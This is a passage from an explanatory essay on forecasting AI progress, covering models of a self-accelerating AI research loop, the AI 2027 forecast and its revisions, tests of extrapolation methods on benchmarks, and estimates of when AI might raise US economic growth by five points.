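Whether the loop goes on accelerating depends on the same exponent p as in the population formula. Cunningham and colleagues derive it for AI research by holding the number of researchers and the amount of compute fixed and asking how today's algorithms affect the discovery of new ones. They do so in two ways. Good algorithms leave fewer easy improvements to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with finding the rest. Let a be the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing algorithms when AI gives no help, b the elasticity of new improvements with respect to AI capability, and c the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

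a + b·c > 1

In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, which is why steady progress takes more and more researchers. If a were 0.4, AI's contribution b·c would have to be more than 0.6 for a + b·c to exceed 1. When the sum is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but the growth rate falls over time unless people keep adding compute or staff. Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee explosive growth, since ideas could become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

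Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in points of the ECI so they can compare it with data. The loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

They published this in September, before METR's assessment. Davidson thinks the assessment shows that a rise in the ECI adds much more research labour than he had believed, which would raise the 9 percent figure. He is still unsure how the loop will turn out, because a shortage of compute may limit what the extra labour can achieve.

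The elasticities can also fall as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code uses 50 percent of the chips' capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. AI might improve such code very quickly, causing a spurt of progress, and then have little left to gain unless it could also speed up the harder parts of training.

Tadepalli wrote the other economic model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If it were one, enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only the second improves, the tasks that still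 need people hold everything back. If only the first improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. For progress to accelerate by itself, both of these returns must be above 1:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

A 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises the research done per unit of compute by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find, and λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, as in the weak-link model of the economy.

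| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates exceed 1, but the efficiency return exceeds it only slightly. The loop sustains itself in 49 percent of simulations that draw each input from its range of uncertainty. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. The loop accelerates in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic's data could narrow the range, but the company redacted estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment.

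The 49 percent is probably too high as a forecast for fixed compute, because the model includes only the compute that runs the automated researchers, not the compute needed for experiments and training.

The same model gives a check on Cotra's tenfold figure. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited chips it can multiply research labour by at most

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

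At the paper's σ of 0.61, a tenfold gain would require AI to do at least 59 percent of the tasks. Claude led 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic in August, which would allow a gain of about 2.2 times. The comparison is loose because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead and its share was rising fast, but it suggests that a tenfold gain would require AI to take over many more tasks than it officially led in August.

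### AI 2027 and its updates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast built on this loop. In its scenario, AI companies automate programming, the automated programmers speed up AI research, and the resulting models speed it up further, until AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

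They also extrapolated the time horizon with shrinking doubling times, which makes the horizon infinite at a finite date, as in the population formula. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it would only mean that AI could do tasks of any length.

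Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how much the doubling times should shrink, and that predictions can differ vastly depending on this choice. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Because a speed-up of 1 means no effect, they extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. If that difference doubles every six months, for example, a speed-up of 1.5 becomes 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after a year and a half.

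The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly:

| Date | Assessment or forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Measured progress at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
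| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The percentages come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before allowing for AI's own help, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take longer than that, because growth in compute and staff would slow. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their dates earlier, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed.

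METR's assessment caused the November change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the feedback loop five months ahead of the scenario. They count a company as having a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The scenario was too fast on most of the quantities it predicted for 2025, but too slow on the one that drives everything after that. Both findings can be true, since the feedback loop could have strengthened only recently. But the evidence that the scenario was too fast comes from many public measurements, while the evidence that reality is five months ahead on the driving quantity comes from one company, one disputed index and METR's guess that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale,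 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 1.74. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is less than half, the factor is below 1.41, and much or all of the five-month lead could disappear.

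## Choosing and testing the quantity

A forecaster can extrapolate a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values or by modelling what makes it change. The Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares the two methods using American epidemic forecasts from the spring of 2020.

### Curve fitting and structural models

The Cleveland Fed's example of curve fitting is a forecast by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which the White House used early in the pandemic. IHME fitted an S-curve to cumulative deaths by adjusting three numbers, which set how fast deaths rose, when the rise was steepest and where it would end. This takes little data and no theory of how a disease spreads. But by using a symmetrical curve, IHME assumed that daily deaths would fall as fast as they had risen, which nobody could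 check until they began to fall.

Ohio State University used a *structural model*, which represents the causes of the trend. It adds a network of contacts to the SIR equations, because people mostly meet the same relatives, colleagues and neighbours. Its parameters represent real things, so the modellers can take recovery times from hospitals or estimate what would happen if the government closed the bars. They couldn't estimate the effect of closing bars from IHME's three numbers, because none of them represents contact between people.

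The extra structure did not improve the long-range forecasts. Both models' March forecasts missed the second wave, while IHME's forecasts from May and June matched deaths well into mid-July. The Cleveland Fed recommends curve fitting for the next few weeks and structural models for choosing policies. People can also learn more when a structural model fails, because they have to find out which assumption was wrong, whereas a curve fitter can just switch to a curve with two humps.

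METR fits a line to its time horizons, while the AI Futures Project uses a structural model with 33 parameters. One parameter sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it alone can move the forecast date for AI taking over all coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

Thomas Kwa proposes a model with eight parameters. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises. People do the remaining tasks, so AI multiplies their work by 1/(1 − f). Kwa guesses that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, which means a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. His median date for f to reach 99 percent is 2032. A model like this can show what a slowdown in compute would do, but Kwa doubts that anyone can test it on past data,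 because AI automated so little research before 2025.

### A test of six methods

Fitted curves are easier to test, because a forecaster can hide the recent data and try to predict it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used this test on six methods of predicting the best models' benchmark scores.

Two of the methods go straight from a model's release date or training compute to its score, using an S-curve. The other four add a step in between. They first extend a general measure of capability z in a straight line, and then convert it into a score:

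z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, σ is the logistic function, and c, d, e and f are constants the researchers fit to the data. The general measure is either a model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best separates the models. An Elo rating has no maximum, so it can keep rising after models reach the top score on a benchmark.

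Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors (root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points:

| General measure | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
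| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The two most accurate methods extend a steady measure over time and then convert it with an S-curve. But the extra step doesn't always help, since going from compute to Elo gave the worst result. The date did better than compute, even though compute is a cause of progress, probably because the date also reflects improvements in algorithms. The test was small, with few leading models and some prediction periods of only two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

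Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three harder benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted that by January 2026 models would solve 54 percent with a simple *scaffold* (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and 87 percent with the best scaffolds. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the same model solved about 74 percent with the minimal scaffold on the benchmark's own leaderboard. The forecast for the best scaffolds was about 6 points too high, and the forecast for a simple scaffold was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out reasoning models and might be too conservative.

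They also expected the best systems to reach 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent in April 2026, so the forecast was good, even though the interval was wide.

The other forecasts are harder to grade. The forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking problems, was a score of 55 to 66 percent by January 2026, but developers often report results that allow several attempts per problem. The forecast for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, was that models would match human experts around December 2026, but its interval runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would be consistent with it.

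### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

All six methods need a benchmark on which some models already score above zero. Ege Erdil, whose Epoch AI essay came up in the first section, considers this the main weakness of extrapolation, though he accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do to some extent. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

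For tasks that AI can't do yet, Erdil starts from the human brain, which can do them with about 10¹⁵ operations per second and 10²⁴ operations of learning by the age of 30. Developers can already afford that much computation, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that finding one takes at most 10⁴⁵ operations in total, a physical limit on the useful computation that evolution could have performed, and that every power of ten up to that limit is equally likely. If developers have used 10³⁰ so far and increase the total a thousandfold by 2030, they cover 3 of the 15 remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, but he thinks the true chance is significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

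Only the computation in this argument is measured, and the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same rule would give 60 percent before halving. Erdil's method is a good reason not to assign zero probability to AI gaining abilities it lacks today, but it can't give a precise date for them.

### Tracking costs in ordinary industries

Cunningham prefers to track measures of efficiency that have improved steadily for decades, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the corn harvest per hectare and how far software can compress a file. If AI becomes really useful to people working on these problems, the measures should improve faster. They are unambiguous and economically important, and they should change before employment does.

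This approach measures results in real industries, so it doesn't need a theory of how test scores turn into useful work. It does assume that the old trend would have continued without AI, and that the industries it tracks are typical. The data also need updating, since one of the main collections, which covers 53 technologies, stops in 2013.

The effect of a faster trend on economic growth is the acceleration multiplied by the affected industries' share of output. If industries that produce a tenth of GDP improve five percentage points a year faster, total output grows about half a point a year faster. Adding five points to economic growth would take an acceleration of ten points a year across half the economy.

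### Why the AI Futures Project chose time horizons, and then changed its mind

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) explains why it bases its forecast on METR's time horizons rather than on expert opinion, revenue, or comparisons with the brain. Experts disagree, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Revenue trends change all the time, and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to human-level AI. Comparisons with the brain have a surprisingly good record, because both Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used them around 2000 to predict human-level AI for the late 2020s. But the paper considers AI's measured performance to have become a better guide to how much compute human-level AI would need.

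To forecast when AI would automate coding from its success on METR's software tasks, the group had to assume what time horizon would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asked whether a horizon of one month at 80 percent reliability would do, or whether it would have to be 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, which take three years at METR's recent rate and six at its older one. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring by 2027, because longer tasks cost more to build and to time.

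By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues saw "huge weaknesses" in the method and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the speed-up of programmers described in the previous section. If uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, the wait until uplift rises from u to U is

T = d·log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where AI can replace a company's programmers. These estimates put that point 21 months away, in the spring of 2028. It would be 44 months away if current uplift were 1.04, his rough lower bound, and 13 months away if it were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees.

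Uplift is closer to what the group wants to predict than a time horizon is, but the data on it are worse. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

### When will AI add five points to growth?

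Suppose someone wants to know when AI will make American output grow five percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so AI would have to add about $1.5 trillion of output in a single year. The table compares four starting points for a forecast. All the dates are illustrative and are meant to show how much the forecast depends on its assumptions.

| Start | What people have measured | What they have to guess | Illustrative dates |
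|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Growth of compute | Compute needed to automate work; speed of adoption; effect on output | 2030 to 2045 |
| Time horizon | Growth of the horizon; roughly, success on real work at one company | Horizon needed to replace workers; speed of adoption; effect on output | 2029 to 2031, or never |
| Revenue | Growth of revenue | Extra output per dollar of revenue; how long growth lasts | 2027 to 2031 |
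| Measured productivity | Output per hour of work | AI's contribution to it; how fast that contribution grows | 2031 to 2035, or never |

**Compute.** With corrected growth rates, Cotra's 2020 model projects that there will be enough compute for transformative AI in 2032. If her estimate of the compute required is too high or too low by up to a factor of a thousand, the date falls between 2029 and 2035. Adding one to ten years for adoption gives the range in the table.

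Even the link between compute and performance has little public data behind it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 AI models and found that only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Most of the models METR tests come from companies that no longer disclose their compute, and none of the 35 downloadable models in the sample had a METR time horizon.

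**Time horizon.** At METR's recent rate, the 50 percent horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028. On the slower trend in OpenAI's internal data, it does so in late 2030. If AI can then do all cognitive work, the weak-link formula with a σ of ½ implies that output eventually rises by 50 percent. That would add about eight percentage points to annual growth if firms adopted AI evenly over five years, but only two if they took twenty. To add five points, adoption could take at most about eight years, or less than four at the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

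**Revenue.** This example assumes that Americans are spending $100 billion a year on AI at the end of 2026 and that this spending triples every year. If each extra dollar spent adds one dollar of output, AI adds five percentage points to annual GDP growth in 2029. If each adds ten dollars, this happens in 2027. If spending only doubles each year, the dates are 2031 and 2028, respectively.

One of the revenue forecasts described earlier assumed that each dollar of revenue adds ten dollars of output, which looks much too high. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about $62 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. With a multiplier of ten, Anthropic alone would have added $620 billion of output, equal to about 2 percent of American GDP. Some of its customers are abroad, but an effect of that size would be hard to reconcile with the survey of executives, most of whom saw no effect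 on productivity. The multiplier could even be below one, because some spending on AI replaces other spending.

**Productivity.** The executives in that survey expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over three years, or about 0.27 points a year. This contribution would have to grow almost nineteenfold to reach five points, which would take until early 2031 if it doubled every year and until 2035 if it doubled every two years. Nobody has a record of AI's past contributions from which to estimate how fast they grow. A contribution of 0.27 points is also hard to detect, because productivity growth often varies by a point or more from year to year.

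Erdil's breakdown of Acemoglu's forecast shows why today's uses of AI wouldn't be enough to add five points to annual growth. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that automation would be profitable for 23 percent of those, and that it would cut their total cost by 15 percent, which is a productivity gain of 17.6 percent. The total gain is then 0.2 × 0.23 × 17.6 percent, or 0.8 percent over ten years. If AI made the same saving on every task in the economy, output would rise by only 17.6 percent, or about 1.6 percent a year. Reaching five points would take much larger savings or new abilities. In a forecast by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that Cunningham cites, full automation helps to triple GDP in 15 years. That is average growth of 7.6 percent a year, between five and six points above the usual rate.

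Extrapolating compute and extrapolating time horizons give roughly similar dates for capable enough AI, between 2028 and 2035. Most of the remaining disagreement is about adoption and its effect on output, so a more precise estimate of compute growth would barely narrow it. For the next year or two, measured productivity is probably the best starting point, because AI's contribution would have to grow so much to reach five points. Measured productivity is a poor guide to the 2030s, because it can't reflect abilities that AI doesn't have yet.

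### Practical tests

A good quantity to extrapolate is close to the outcome, but counting the steps between them can mislead. Getting from AI revenue to economic output takes few steps, but the most important one is a multiplier that nobody has measured well. It is more useful to count how many steps are guesses and test how far the forecast date moves when each guess varies within a plausible range.

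The links and the measuring instrument also have to be stable. Costa compared seven models that METR had tested on both its original set of tasks and the larger one from January 2026. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). On that estimate, switching to the new set would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 5.8 months without any change in the AI models. Seven models are too few to be sure, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31.

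Agreement between forecasts can also come from shared data. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 measurements came from METR. Costa recommends that forecasters commit to a method in advance and score it against later results, much as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they graded *AI 2027*.

Forecasters should also ask who might react to the trend, and whether the reaction would change the quantity or only the outcome. Developers can train their models for a benchmark, which raises the score more than the ability behind it. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people target it. No company can inflate national productivity this way. Workers who lose their jobs might win rules that slow adoption, which would reduce AI's effect on output while training compute kept growing.

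A forecaster should write down in advance what would show that the chosen quantity no longer tracks AI's impact. For someone who relies on time horizons, this could be a 500-hour horizon with little improvement on a fixed set of tasks from real companies. For someone who relies on revenue, it could be two more years of rapid sales growth while Cunningham's efficiency measures stay on their old trends.

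People who expect slow progress also need warning signs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that this group should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. At METR's recent doubling time, the 50 percent horizon would reach two working weeks around March 2027.
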